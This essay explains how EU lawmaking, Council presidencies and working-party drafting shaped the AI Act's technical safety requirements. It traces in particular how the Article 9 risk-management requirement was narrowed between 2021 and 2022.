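# How the procedure of EU lawmaking shaped the technical safety requirements of the AI Act

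## How an EU law is made, and what the AI Act first proposed

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI and sets safety requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. It also places separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their own products. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. National governments and the European Parliament agreed on a text in December 2023, and the law came into force in August 2024. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the main high-risk requirements, a few days before they were due to apply.

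The requirements changed considerably between the Commission's proposal and the present text. Some changes reflect what governments, companies or members of Parliament wanted, while others may owe more to procedure: which country was drafting at the time, how many weeks it had left, and what majority it needed. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the EU makes laws and what the Commission first proposed.

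### The ordinary legislative procedure

With few exceptions, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose EU laws. It sends each proposal to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council of the EU, where ministers and officials of the 27 member states negotiate and vote. Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text.

Parliament and the Council can examine a proposal up to three times, in rounds called readings. The first reading has no time limit, and Parliament can amend the text by a simple majority of the votes cast. At second reading, each side has three months, which it can extend by one, and Parliament needs an absolute majority of its members (361 of 720) to amend or reject the Council's position. Both sides therefore have reason to settle early, and they nearly always do. In *The ordinary legislative procedure*, the Council of the EU reports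 that more than 85% of laws pass at first reading or at the start of the second. For the 2019–2024 term, in which Parliament passed the AI Act, the figure was 100%, according to the European Parliament's guide, *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*.

A proposal passes through three levels of the Council. First, a working party of national officials goes through the draft article by article. For the AI Act this was the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society. The next level is Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, which takes the politically sensitive points. The highest level is the ministers. One member state holds the Council's presidency for six months. It chairs the meetings, writes the successive redrafts (compromise texts), and negotiates with Parliament on the Council's behalf.

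On 12 October 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, gave the other delegations in the working party, the Council's lowest level, two weeks to comment in writing on the first 29 articles. Eighteen states replied, and Slovenian officials used those replies and the meetings to produce a single redraft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021). A year later Czechia, then holding the presidency, took a finished text from the working party to ministers in six weeks. The working party discussed it on 25 October 2022, and the presidency then sent a final version to the ambassadors for 18 November, as Europe.Table reported in *AI Act* (2022). Ministers adopted it on 6 December as a general approach, the Council's agreed position before it negotiates with Parliament. A general approach shows Parliament where governments stand, but it does not replace the Council's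 formal vote at first reading.

In Parliament, a lead committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's changes and later speaks for it in negotiations. The other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow the proposal. The internal market and civil liberties committees jointly led work on the AI Act, so it had two rapporteurs, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache. Their draft report of April 2022 drew more than 3,000 amendments, according to a European Commission web page. The full Parliament voted on its position on 14 June 2023, according to *The AI Act is coming*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

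Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in trilogues, informal talks that aim at one agreed text. Each institution must still approve the result, so the formal "first reading" comes after the deal. Parliament's vote of June 2023 only set out its negotiating position. Parliament adopted its legal position at first reading on 13 March 2024, three months after the deal, in the resolution *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

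### Voting in the Council

The Council decides on such laws by qualified majority. At least 55% of member states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and together they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Thirteen states can therefore block a text whatever their population. A smaller group can block it only if it has at least four members that together represent more than 35% of the EU's population. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014), writing for Parliament's research service, describe the four-member minimum as a limit on large states' ability to join forces against a proposal.

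An abstention counts as a vote against, as the Council of the EU notes in *Qualified majority*, so an undecided government is as much of a problem for the presidency as one that objects. When the presidency rewrites an article, it looks for wording that keeps a blocking minority from forming and does not have to satisfy every government. A concession to one large state can matter more than concessions to several small ones.

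### Who held the presidency, and when

Seven Council presidencies handled the original law, and two handled the amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates of the formal votes below come mainly from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The best record of the working-party stages up to mid-2022 is the French presidency's account, the Council's *Progress report* (2022). The European Parliament (2023) lists the months of the trilogues, and the Council's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) gives the dates of the amendment's first steps.

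| Presidency | Term | Stage of the file |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | January–June 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act (21 April); working party begins discussion |
| Slovenia | July–December 2021 | Working party goes through the whole text; first partial compromise text, on Articles 1 to 7 (29 November) |
| France | January–June 2022 | Compromise texts on Articles 8 to 85; progress report (16 May) |
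| Czechia | July–December 2022 | Further compromise texts; ministers adopt the general approach (6 December) |
| Sweden | January–June 2023 | Parliament votes on its position (14 June); trilogues begin |
| Spain | July–December 2023 | Trilogues continue; provisional agreement (9 December) |
| Belgium | January–June 2024 | Parliament's first-reading vote (13 March); Council's final approval (21 May) |
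| Denmark | July–December 2025 | Commission proposes the amendment (19 November) |
| Cyprus | January–June 2026 | Coreper agrees a mandate (13 March); trilogues begin (26 March); provisional agreement (7 May); Council's final approval (29 June) |

Hungary and Poland chaired the Council in the year between Belgium and Denmark, when neither the AI Act nor its amendment was under negotiation. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

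Timing alone determined who drafted some parts of the Act. Articles 8 to 15 of the proposal contained the safety requirements for high-risk systems. Slovenia had collected comments on them but did not redraft Articles 8 to 22, citing "time constraints", so the job passed to France.

### The proposal of April 2021

The Commission built the AI Act on the EU law that governs the safety of machinery, toys and lifts. Under that law, a manufacturer shows before sale that its product meets a set of general requirements, technical standards supply much of the detail, and national market surveillance authorities check products once they are on the market. These authorities are also the AI Act's main enforcers. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 Decision that serves as a template for EU product-safety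 rules.

The Commission had considered options ranging from a voluntary labelling scheme to mandatory requirements for every AI system. It chose binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* defends this approach as "limited to the minimum necessary requirements". The Commission had already dropped some bolder ideas by then. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius recall that a leaked version of its 2020 White Paper contained a moratorium on facial recognition that the published version left out.

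The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans unacceptable uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems may go on the market if they meet the proposal's requirements. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, such as letting people know that they are talking to a machine. The great majority of AI systems, including spam filters and video games, fall into the lowest level and carry no new duties.

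A system could be high-risk in two ways. It could be a product that existing EU law required an outside body to assess, or a safety component of such a product. The European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), gives software in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Or it could have one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas and included scoring exams, weighing the reliability of evidence for the police, and checking travel documents. Every system with a listed use was high-risk, and the Commission could later add uses within the eight areas if they were at least as risky as those already there. The product laws were listed in Annex II of the proposal and are in Annex I of the final Act. The requirements would not apply directly to cars and aircraft; the Commission would only have to take them into account when it wrote later rules for those sectors.

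The proposal placed the heaviest demands for high-risk systems on the provider, broadly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Article 9 required a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider had to identify "known and foreseeable risks", estimate those that could arise in intended use and in "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and add any risks found by monitoring after sale. It had to remove risks through design as far as possible before relying on safeguards and warnings, and to test the system before sale against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance. Any remaining risk had to be "judged acceptable". The article did not specify who would decide this or on what scale, so in practice the decision fell first to the provider.

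Article 10 was worded more strictly, requiring training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Articles 11 to 13 required technical documentation, automatic logs, and instructions that disclosed the system's limits. Under Article 14, the provider had to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system should be able to understand what it can and cannot do, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output, and stop it. Article 15 required an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against tampering with training data. Article 8 tied all these requirements to the system's intended purpose, so a flaw that was acceptable in one use might breach them in another.

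For AI in products, the outside body that already assessed the product would also check these requirements. Providers would assess the systems listed in Annex III themselves, except for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, which needed a third party. The Commission argued for self-assessment on the grounds that the sector was young and expertise in auditing AI was only starting to develop. In its 2020 consultation, more than half of the respondents who gave a view on enforcement favoured combining self-assessment before sale with enforcement afterwards, with particular support from business associations. Providers could meet the requirements by following technical standards or by finding their own solution from general engineering or scientific knowledge.

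The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models because whether a system was high-risk depended on its intended purpose, and a model that can do almost anything has no particular purpose. Safety duties would begin only when someone built the model into a listed product or use. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noticed a related weakness in the ban on manipulative systems, which a vendor could try to avoid by selling a general-purpose system and leaving the customer to configure it.

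### What counts as stronger or weaker

The effect of changing a text like this is not always easy to judge. The French presidency wrote in its progress report that many of the high-risk requirements had been "clarified and adapted to make them less stringent or burdensome", but this does not show whether the changes made systems less safe or only easier to document. Five questions help to determine what a change did.

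1. How many systems does the requirement cover? In April 2026 the Cypriot presidency offered Parliament a narrower definition of "safety component". Such a change can leave every word of Article 9 in place and still take systems out of its reach.
2. Which risks count? The French presidency restricted risk management to risks that a provider could address with "reasonable and realistic measures".
3. How much must the provider do? Data "free of errors" is a higher demand than data with few errors.
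4. How much does the provider decide for itself? It may be free to choose a method, to judge what risk is acceptable, or even to decide whether its system is high-risk at all.
5. Can anyone enforce the duty? That takes an authority with the power to act, wording clear enough to establish a breach, and a date. The 2026 amendment moved the date for high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products. Until then no authority can enforce them.

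A single compromise text can tighten some rules and loosen others. Slovenia's compromise text extended the ban on social scoring to private companies and added insurance to the high-risk list. It also removed police crime analytics from that list and slightly widened the purposes for which police could use real-time biometric identification in public.

For high-risk systems, the baseline for comparison is the proposal of April 2021. That proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models, so any duty looks like a gain against it. For these models, it is more informative to compare the final Act with Parliament's position of June 2023.

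A narrower duty may also be more workable. Hardly any large data set is free of errors, so a provider that took the original Article 10 literally could not have complied, and an authority would have had to choose which of many offenders to pursue. A softer standard requires less on paper but might achieve more. Still, companies and ministries will call any change that spares them effort "workable", so the claim needs better support than the word of whoever asked for the change.

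## What the presidency can do, and how far it shapes outcomes

The EU treaties give the Council presidency almost no powers. They provide that it rotates equally among the member states and that the Council meets when its president convenes it. Almost everything else a presidency does, including writing compromise texts, comes from the Council's rules of procedure or from habits governments have built up since 1958. *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (Häge, 2019), a review of the research, distinguishes scheduling power, the ability to decide which files get meeting time and when, from proposal-making power, the ability to shape a law's content by writing the texts that governments negotiate over.

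### Scheduling power and proposal-making power

The Council's rules of procedure put the presidency in charge of the calendar of meetings and the draft agendas. The presidency also decides how long the Council spends on each item and in what order. In practice, much of the scheduling depends on the supply of meeting rooms and interpreters. Months before a term begins, the future chairs of the working parties submit their requests, which together usually exceed what the Council has available. One official at the presidency country's mission in Brussels then chooses among them. Häge (2017), in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, interviewed two of these officials and describes the presidency's own priorities as one of the main criteria.

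Any member state, or the Commission, can ask for an item to go on the agenda, and a simple majority of states can overrule the presidency on procedure. Governments seldom have much reason to challenge the schedule, because a presidency can hold a file back for six months at most, and forcing a change disrupts everyone's planning for a small gain. They also benefit from the arrangement, since a government works harder on files it cares about and each one eventually holds the presidency.

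The presidency's power to propose compromises has no formal basis. Its compromise texts carry weight because the other governments expect it to find an agreement and, to help it, share information they don't share with each other. In private talks known as confessionals, each government tells the presidency what it wants and how far it would compromise. The presidency also keeps the single negotiating text, so the other governments start from its wording. It also judges when support is wide enough to call a vote or declare a consensus.

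The presidency's influence is limited because any state can propose its own amendments, and the final text still needs a qualified majority. Warntjen (2008) adds in *The Council Presidency* that the presidency's information advantage may shrink as talks go on and governments learn each other's positions. Commission officials also attend the meetings and can thwart a presidency's attempt to mislead other governments. A government that dislikes the current presidency's text can wait for the next presidency.

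In its handbook for presidencies, the Council calls the presidency "by definition, neutral and impartial" and forbids it to favour its own preferences or those of another state. That wording has hardly changed since at least 1996. The Council accepts in the same passage that the order of business will reflect "the political priorities that the Presidency wishes to set for its semester". A government may therefore use its term to push a file it likes, but it may not tilt the content. Many presidencies send separate people to chair the meeting and to speak for their country, which helps maintain this distinction. The Council also acknowledges that writing compromise proposals "inevitably means that political choices have to be made".

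### What happens when the presidency has a stake

Political scientists disagree about what a presidency does when it badly wants a particular result. In *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union* (2006), Jonas Tallberg first explains why governments give the chair powers. Without a chair, agendas become overcrowded or keep shifting. Talks can also fail even when a deal is possible, because each government hides how much it would concede. A chair that hears everyone's limits in confidence can find the deal.

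The same knowledge can help the presidency steer the outcome toward its own preference. Suppose that a sufficient majority would accept any figure between 40 and 60, and that only the presidency knows this. If it prefers 60, it can propose 60 and tell the others that nothing lower will pass. They cannot easily check whether agreement requires 60 or the presidency merely prefers it. The presidency also controls the text, so it can keep some options under discussion and exclude others.

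Häge summarises Tallberg's main examples. In 1999 the German presidency secured unanimous agreement on a reform of EU farm policy that closely followed a German position paper. In 2000 the French presidency, chairing the talks on the Treaty of Nice, presented "compromise proposals" that in effect set out France's own position. In both cases it is hard to separate the influence of the presidency from that of the country holding it, because Germany and France are among the largest member states.

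Mareike Kleine, in *Informal Governance in the European Union* (2013), expects something close to the opposite. Her theory begins with the Council's habit of seeking consensus even where a majority could outvote the rest. The majority accommodates a government under serious pressure at home, since forcing it to comply might damage cooperation later. But every government has an incentive to exaggerate its domestic troubles. On Kleine's account, the presidency has to judge which claims are genuine, and the other governments trust its judgement only if it has nothing to gain.

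A presidency with an unusual position of its own therefore cannot broker the deal, since whatever it recommends looks self-serving. Its sensible course is to set the file aside for its six-month term, and Kleine's main case fits this. Britain had serious reservations about the EU directive on working time, and when it took the chair in 1992 it stalled the negotiations rather than trying to rewrite the text. Portugal, which held the presidency in the first half of that year, was also in the minority. The Council adopted the directive in 1993, after both terms had ended.

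Häge regards the two theories as complements. Tallberg's explains why the presidency manages the agenda and represents the Council, while Kleine's explains its role in judging claims and calling votes. But they conflict on outcomes when a presidency holds an extreme position. Tallberg's theory allows the text to move towards that position, whereas Kleine's predicts little movement until the next country takes over. When the presidency already agrees with the majority, the outcome cannot distinguish the theories, because the file advances and the result is close to the presidency's position whether or not the presidency had any influence.

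Some scholars think the chair is a burden, because a government that wants a reputation for fairness or a long list of finished laws may give up more than it would have as an ordinary member. In 2007, for example, the German presidency dropped its accommodating line on energy relations with Russia to build a common position that eastern member states could support. *The Presidency Effect*, a paper on governments that change their stance while they hold the chair, points out that such a change can be decisive when the government had been in the minority. The shift in outcome then comes from the government dropping its opposition and has little to do with who writes the text.

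### Evidence on scheduling

The broadest test of scheduling power is Häge's study of how the Council divided its working-party time between 1995 and 2014. He took 78,959 entries from Council records, kept only the working-party meetings, and calculated the share of each month's meeting time that went to each of 17 policy areas. He excluded August, when there are hardly any meetings, which left 220 months across 40 presidency terms.

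For each policy area he first removed the long-term trend, so that a gradual rise in, say, justice policy would not count as the work of any one presidency. He then split what remained into parts:

share in a month = average + effect of the presidency term + effect of the calendar month + remainder

Häge found that differences between presidency terms accounted for 37% of the variance in the share of Council meeting time spent on research policy, 29% for telecommunications, 29% for development and 28% for fisheries. In most other areas the figure was above 10%. It would be close to zero if presidencies only followed an inherited timetable and reacted to events. Häge treated telecommunications and information society as one area, which is also the field of the working party that later handled the AI Act. In that area, a typical presidency term moved the share of meeting time up or down by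 29% of its average. With a swing of that size, an area that normally took 4% of the Council's time would get a little under 3% in some terms and a little over 5% in others.

Environmental policy was the major exception, at 0%. Häge explains that a single working party handles all domestic environmental law and by convention meets every week, so a presidency has no room to add or remove meetings. It could still choose what to discuss in them. An earlier study by Warntjen, which Häge cites, found that governments whose parties cared more about the environment adopted a larger share of the pending environmental proposals during their terms. The two results are compatible if presidencies change the order of the files but not the number of meeting hours.

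Häge acknowledges that his percentages show only that attention changed when the presidency changed, because he had no direct measure of each presidency's priorities. Any other cause that lasted about six months and coincided with a term would look the same in his data, such as a large proposal that reached the Council in January and needed intensive work until June. He calls his analysis a "hoop test" because a result of zero everywhere would have refuted the idea of scheduling power, while a positive result gives it only moderate support.

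Case studies fill part of the gap, because they can follow what a government wanted and what it then did. In workplace health and safety, presidencies held by countries with low standards scheduled fewer meetings and made less effort to advance negotiations than those held by countries with high standards. The German presidency of 1999 went further and used delay as a way of changing the content of a directive on scrapped cars. Governments had already informally agreed on the directive, but the presidency postponed its formal adoption and used the months to assemble a blocking minority.

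*Brokering Deals in EU Trilogues?* (Laloux, Delreux and Mercenier, 2026) examines the 158 legislative files that were pending when Belgium began its presidency of January to June 2024. It classifies 84 of them as priorities, based on the programme Belgium had published the month before. Belgium reached a deal with Parliament on 47 of the 84 priority files (56%), compared with 11 of the other 74 (15%).

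The researchers wanted to measure deals that Belgium itself had brokered, so their sample of 158 files leaves out those that negotiators had already settled under Spain, including the AI Act. The sample does include a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI, but it was not a Belgian priority and Belgium did not reach a deal on it.

To check whether Belgium had simply listed the files that were easiest to finish, Laloux and colleagues controlled for six other characteristics, including the proposal's age, its complexity and the number of meetings between members of Parliament and interest groups. Priority status still mattered a great deal. They describe priority files as 6.7 times more likely to end in a deal, but that figure makes sense only as an odds ratio, since the raw percentages differ by a factor of just under four. Priority files had also attracted more attention from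 interest groups and taken up more Council meetings than other files, which suggests that they were not the easiest to finish.

One of these controls is doubtful. The researchers used the number of Council meetings on a file to measure disagreement among governments, and were surprised to find that priority files with more meetings were more likely to end in a deal. They suggest that disagreement gives the presidency more room to mediate. A simpler explanation is that a presidency uses its scheduling power to hold more meetings on files it intends to close. The researchers also accept that Belgian officials may have known which files were close to agreement, and the age of a proposal is a poor proxy for that knowledge. Even so, a gap of 41 percentage points is large, and it is consistent with the meeting data and the case studies.

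### Evidence on outcomes

Any influence the presidency has on a law's content is harder to measure, because researchers must estimate what the law would have contained without it. Three quantitative studies tried this with the same data, from the "Decision-making in the European Union" project. Its researchers interviewed experts about 66 Commission proposals pending between 1999 and 2001, when the EU had 15 members. For each disputed issue the experts placed every government, the Commission and Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100, with the most extreme positions at the two ends. They also scored how much each cared about the issue, which political scientists call salience.

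The usual estimate of the outcome without any special influence is the compromise model. It takes the average of all positions and gives more weight to governments that have more power and care more:

outcome = Σ(salience × power × position) / Σ(salience × power)

Power here means voting power, which the studies measure with the Shapley–Shubik index. The index measures how often each government would turn a losing coalition into a winning one if governments joined one by one, counted over every possible order.

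In an invented council of three states, A, B and C, a law needs A's vote and at least one other. The states can vote in favour in six possible orders. A casts the vote that passes the law in four of them, B in one and C in one. The states are negotiating over how much safety testing to require, on a scale from 0 (none, as at present) to 100.

| State | Position | Salience | Power (in sixths) | Salience × power | Salience × power × position |
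|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 | 4 | 100 | 2,000 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 2,400 |
| C | 100 | 60 | 1 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Total | | | | 200 | 10,400 |

The predicted outcome is 10,400 divided by 200, or 52. This is well above what A, the most powerful state, wants, because A does not care much about the issue and C does. If C's salience fell from 60 to 20, the prediction would drop to 40.

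If C holds the presidency and the actual result is 58, C has done better than the model predicted, perhaps because it held the presidency. But B has also done better, because 58 is closer than the predicted 52 to B's preferred outcome of 60, and B may have done nothing to bring that about. Any study of this kind has to separate power from luck like B's.

The compromise model also assumes that governments want an agreement enough to meet somewhere in the middle. Warntjen was not convinced of this, so he repeated his tests with a model of hard bargaining, the pivot model. In this model, the outcome is the preferred position of the least enthusiastic government whose vote the majority still needs. In the invented council, that government is A. Nothing can pass without A, and B and C both prefer 20 to the present 0, so A can insist on 20. If no sufficient majority wants to move in either direction,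 the law stays as it is.

*The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making* (Schalk, Torenvlied and colleagues, 2007) added a term for the presidency to the compromise model. The term improved the model's predictions, but only for the country that held the chair in the final stages of decision-making. *The council presidency in the European Union* (Thomson, 2008) measured how far each government's position lay from the outcome. It found that, after controlling for other influences such as how extreme a government's position was, outcomes were more favourable to the government in the chair at the time of adoption than to the others.

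Warntjen objected that neither study should have compared distances across issues. For a proposal on an EU education programme, one scale in the data ran from no funding to €2.5 billion, and another ran from the phrase "European Dimension of Education" to the phrase "European Education Area". Both differences count as 100 points. He therefore tested only whether the outcome on each issue was closer to the government's preferred position than the model predicted. This avoids the problem, but it counts a gain of one point the same as a gain of fifty.

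His data covered 94 issues and 15 governments, which gave 1,381 observations after leaving out a few missing positions. To account for luck, he controlled for whether the Commission and Parliament supported the same change as the government. The estimates below are of a government's chance of beating the prediction. They come from his fullest models, which use the 1,041 observations with complete information.

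| Prediction | Commission support | Not presiding at final adoption | Presiding at final adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot model | No | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Pivot model | Yes | 32.4% | 55.7% |
| Compromise model | No | 28.2% | 43.7% |
| Compromise model | Yes | 49.9% | 66.3% |

For a government without the Commission's support, holding the presidency at final adoption added about 16 percentage points in either model. The Commission's support added somewhat more, 18 to 22 points. Warntjen found no reliable benefit from presiding at any other time, whether when the Commission introduced the proposal, when the Council reached its political agreement at first reading, or in the months between.

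### Problems with the outcome studies

Three studies with different methods agree, but they use the same data, so its faults affect all three. Only one country can preside when a law is adopted, so Warntjen's result depends on at most 94 of his 1,381 observations, one for each issue. If Kleine is right, those observations are also not a representative sample, because governments with unusual positions shelve the file during their terms, and the Council then adopts it under a presidency that already agrees with the majority. A researcher would then find outcomes close to the presidency's position even if presidencies never changed the text.

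Timing causes a similar problem in the last weeks of a negotiation. If a text is nearly finished in May, an outgoing presidency that likes it will hurry to close the deal, while one that dislikes it may leave it to its successor in July. Over many laws, the country holding the presidency at adoption will therefore tend to be one that is content with the result. Warntjen raises this possibility himself and writes that the presidency may influence the timing of Council decisions more than their content.

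Warntjen found no presidency advantage at the point when governments reached their political agreement in the Council. The estimated effect there was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the advantage came from writing compromise texts, it should have appeared at that stage, since most of the drafting comes before it. Warntjen concludes that private information and time pressure near the end explain the advantage better than control of the text. This is a weak test, however, because he had few cases. It also depends on his choice to date the final stage by the signature of the law. By that rule, the AI Act would be credited to the Belgian presidency, although the Spanish presidency concluded the deal.

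The data are also old, and the Council has grown considerably since they were collected. Häge reads a later study by Javier Arregui and Robert Thomson (2009) as a sign that the presidency's influence may have waned after the 2004 enlargement, but his 2019 review lists the same study among those that found an effect, so the question remains largely open. Vaznonytė explains in *Entrepreneurs of Compromise?* that the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 moved high politics to a permanent president of the European Council, where heads of government meet, and left the rotating presidency with the legislative agenda and mediation between governments. Those are the tasks that matter for an ordinary law, but the three outcome studies cannot show how much influence they give the presidency today. More recent research by Häge and by Laloux and colleagues covers years after 2009, but it measures attention and deals,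 not content. On content, Laloux and colleagues read the literature as showing that a presidency generally cannot tilt outcomes disproportionately towards its national interest.

Most case studies support the same conclusion. Besides Kleine's work on the working time directive, Häge cites Germany's last-minute attempt to bring a draft directive on industrial pollution closer to German standards. Other governments resisted fiercely, but parts of the change still reached the final law. Rüdiger Wurzel, who wrote that case study, treated this as an exception.

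Case studies are also biased, because researchers tend to pick famous disputes, in which every government is watching the presidency. A small change to a technical article would attract less notice. Häge leaves open whether presidencies succeed because their gains are too small for other governments to contest or because those governments do not notice them. Either kind of gain would be hard to detect in a study of a famous dispute.

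Studies of the EU budget are some help here, because the Council cannot shelve a budget as easily as a directive. Deniz Aksoy (2010) found that countries holding the presidency during budget negotiations received a larger share of the money. Allison Carnegie and Nikolay Marinov (2017) found that presidencies steered more development aid to their country's former colonies. Häge finds these results puzzling, because money is easy to count and the other governments could have objected. Still, these results make it harder to attribute the whole effect on outcomes to selection and timing. The presidency probably has some influence on content, but Warntjen's figure of 16 points is likely to overstate it, and the evidence for scheduling power is much firmer.

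### How a neutral presidency can still weaken a law

A compromise text may weaken a law's requirements even if the presidency has no preference of its own. Governments that want stricter rules usually prefer a mild law to none, so they have little reason to block one, but governments that want looser rules may be content with no law. A presidency seeking a qualified majority therefore has to make most of its concessions to the latter.

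*Why no Gridlock?* (Warntjen, 2017) studies such concessions in environmental policy between 2004 and 2009. It distinguishes three kinds of request: exemptions for some sectors or situations, more time before the rules apply, and a lower standard. When the EU brought airlines into its emissions trading scheme, several eastern member states argued that allowances based on past emissions would penalise young and fast-growing carriers. The presidency's compromise proposal added a special reserve for these carriers, and the final directive kept it. On air quality, several governments obtained higher limits for some pollutants and longer transition periods.

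In Warntjen's data, the Council accepted most requests of this kind at least in part. He does not claim to have shown that the concessions prevented deadlock, since governments may also have traded votes or persuaded each other. He also collected only requests to restrict a law, so his figures cannot show whether requests to strengthen one succeed more often.

His findings make any presidency redraft harder to interpret. If a new text relaxes a duty, the presidency may have wanted the change itself, or it may have made the change to win a majority. The delegations' written comments are the best way to tell, because they show which governments had asked for the change before the presidency drafted it.

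## Working-party drafting and the risk management requirement

The Council has released many of the written comments on the AI Act, so readers can sometimes trace a phrase in a compromise text to the government that asked for it. Article 9, on risk management, suits such tracing because it attracted little public argument. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, wrote that its requirements did "not seem to be that controversial" and expected them to change little. Yet the article largely determines how much safety work a provider must do. Schuett describes it as a backup. After meeting the Act's specific requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight, the provider uses Article 9 to find the remaining risks and reduce them to an acceptable level.

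### How the working party produced its texts

The Council's table of 18 November 2021 sets out seventeen states' replies to the Slovenian presidency's request for comments. It runs to more than 250 pages and prints each paragraph of the Commission's proposal beside the wording that governments suggested and their reasons. Slovakia complained that the two-week deadline had left it no time to draft amendments, so it sent only remarks. Slovakia and Denmark both entered scrutiny reservations, meaning that they were still examining the proposal and might change their position. The Netherlands asked the presidency to put thoroughness before speed. A short deadline favours governments that already have wording to offer, because a presidency short of time can copy suggested text more easily than it can act on a general concern.

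France sent its version of Articles 8 to 15 to the other governments on 13 January 2022 in a note (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) and put it on the working party's agenda for 18 January. In the note, France marked additions in bold, struck through deletions, and explained most of the changes in a sentence or two. It followed with its complete version of the law in June.

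The cover note to the general approach, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), has the same title as the French note and records how the Czech presidency reached an agreed text. The presidency wrote four redrafts in less than five months. On 5 July 2022 the working party debated a paper on policy options, and the presidency used the results to write a second compromise text. Governments' reactions led to a third, which the working party discussed on 22 and 29 September. The presidency wrote a fourth text after another round of written comments, and the final one after two more meetings and some last written remarks. Coreper approved it unanimously in November and sent it to ministers unchanged.

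In the 2021 table, governments suggested edits to the Commission's wording. By the third compromise proposal, they were commenting on the presidency's text instead. The form in the Council of the European Union's *Member State comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA* has columns for the presidency's text, suggested wording and reasons, and no longer includes the Commission's proposal. A government that preferred the original wording of a paragraph therefore had to request its return.

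### Where the changes to Article 9 came from

Several of France's edits to the high-risk requirements closely follow member states' written comments. Estonia had asked the Council to specify that Article 9 concerned risks to "health, safety and fundamental rights", and France added those words. Estonia also wanted to delete half a sentence on the limits of testing because it was "not saying anything from legal perspective", and France deleted it as "not needed from the legal perspective". Spain had suggested that providers should reduce the risks they had "identified and evaluated", and France added that phrase too. Slovakia wanted the state of the art to be taken into account for all the high-risk requirements, and France moved the mention of it into Article 8, which covers them all. After Poland asked for an age limit in the paragraph on children, France wrote "persons under the age of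 18".

The French presidency also used a suggestion from its own delegation. In October 2021 the delegation had written that some requirements conflict, such as accuracy with robustness and privacy with fairness. Three months later the presidency used the same examples to justify a new clause, under which providers seek "an appropriate balance" when they implement the requirements. It left out the delegation's proposal that providers make the balance explicit. The change is modest, and Denmark had asked for clarification of the same paragraph, but a national position passed almost directly into the presidency's draft and from there into the final Act.

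Czechia also acted on its earlier comments when it held the presidency. In 2021 it had objected to the phrase "the most appropriate risk management measures" in the paragraph on testing, because it was unclear who would decide which measures those were. It had also suggested extending a special rule for banks to more financial institutions. Schuett's comparison of the drafts shows that the Czech presidency removed the phrase. It also widened the special rule to any provider that already had to manage risks under the law of its sector, so that such a provider could use its existing procedures. The phrase was later restored, and the wider rule was kept.

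Requests to extend Article 9 were less successful. Portugal proposed an extra step in which providers would evaluate "broader societal harms", and gave the example of a digital assistant that promotes certain products or ideologies over others. Slovakia wanted the article to cover systemic risks. France adopted neither suggestion, and neither is in the general approach. Schuett later recommended clarifying that providers should manage collective and societal risks as well as risks to individuals.

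The French redraft of January 2022 also narrowed the article in three ways:

- Providers had to identify only the risks "most likely to occur" in view of the system's intended purpose.
- The article covered only risks that a provider could reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information.
- France deleted point (b) of paragraph 2, which required providers to estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

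The French presidency said the first two changes clarified which risks the article addressed. It explained the deletion by saying that another point now covered the risks of intended use. That was correct, but the other point did not cover misuse, and the presidency did not mention misuse in its explanation.

The loss may have been partly accidental. The general approach still referred to the deleted point (b), and its article on human oversight still covered foreseeable misuse. But Schuett notes that France and Czechia also removed misuse from the paragraph on acceptable risk, which is hard to explain as an accident.

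In the released comments on Article 9, no government asked to limit the requirement to likely risks or to risks that providers can reasonably reduce. Portugal came closest when it wrote that providers cannot foresee every use of a system and that many duties are practicable only for the organisation using it. Belgium reported a general view that the high-risk requirements were too strict, and Sweden wanted Articles 8 to 15 "re-made". But the Council blacked out several comments on Article 9 before releasing the table of comments, Germany's views are not in it, and governments also spoke in the meetings. The public documents therefore don't show whether the two limits were France's own preference or its answer to other governments.

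Both limits from the first draft were still in the general approach, word for word, after four Czech redrafts. Ministers had little reason to notice them. In the cover note, Coreper told ministers that many high-risk requirements had become "more technically feasible and less burdensome", and gave data quality and small companies' paperwork as examples, but did not mention Article 9.

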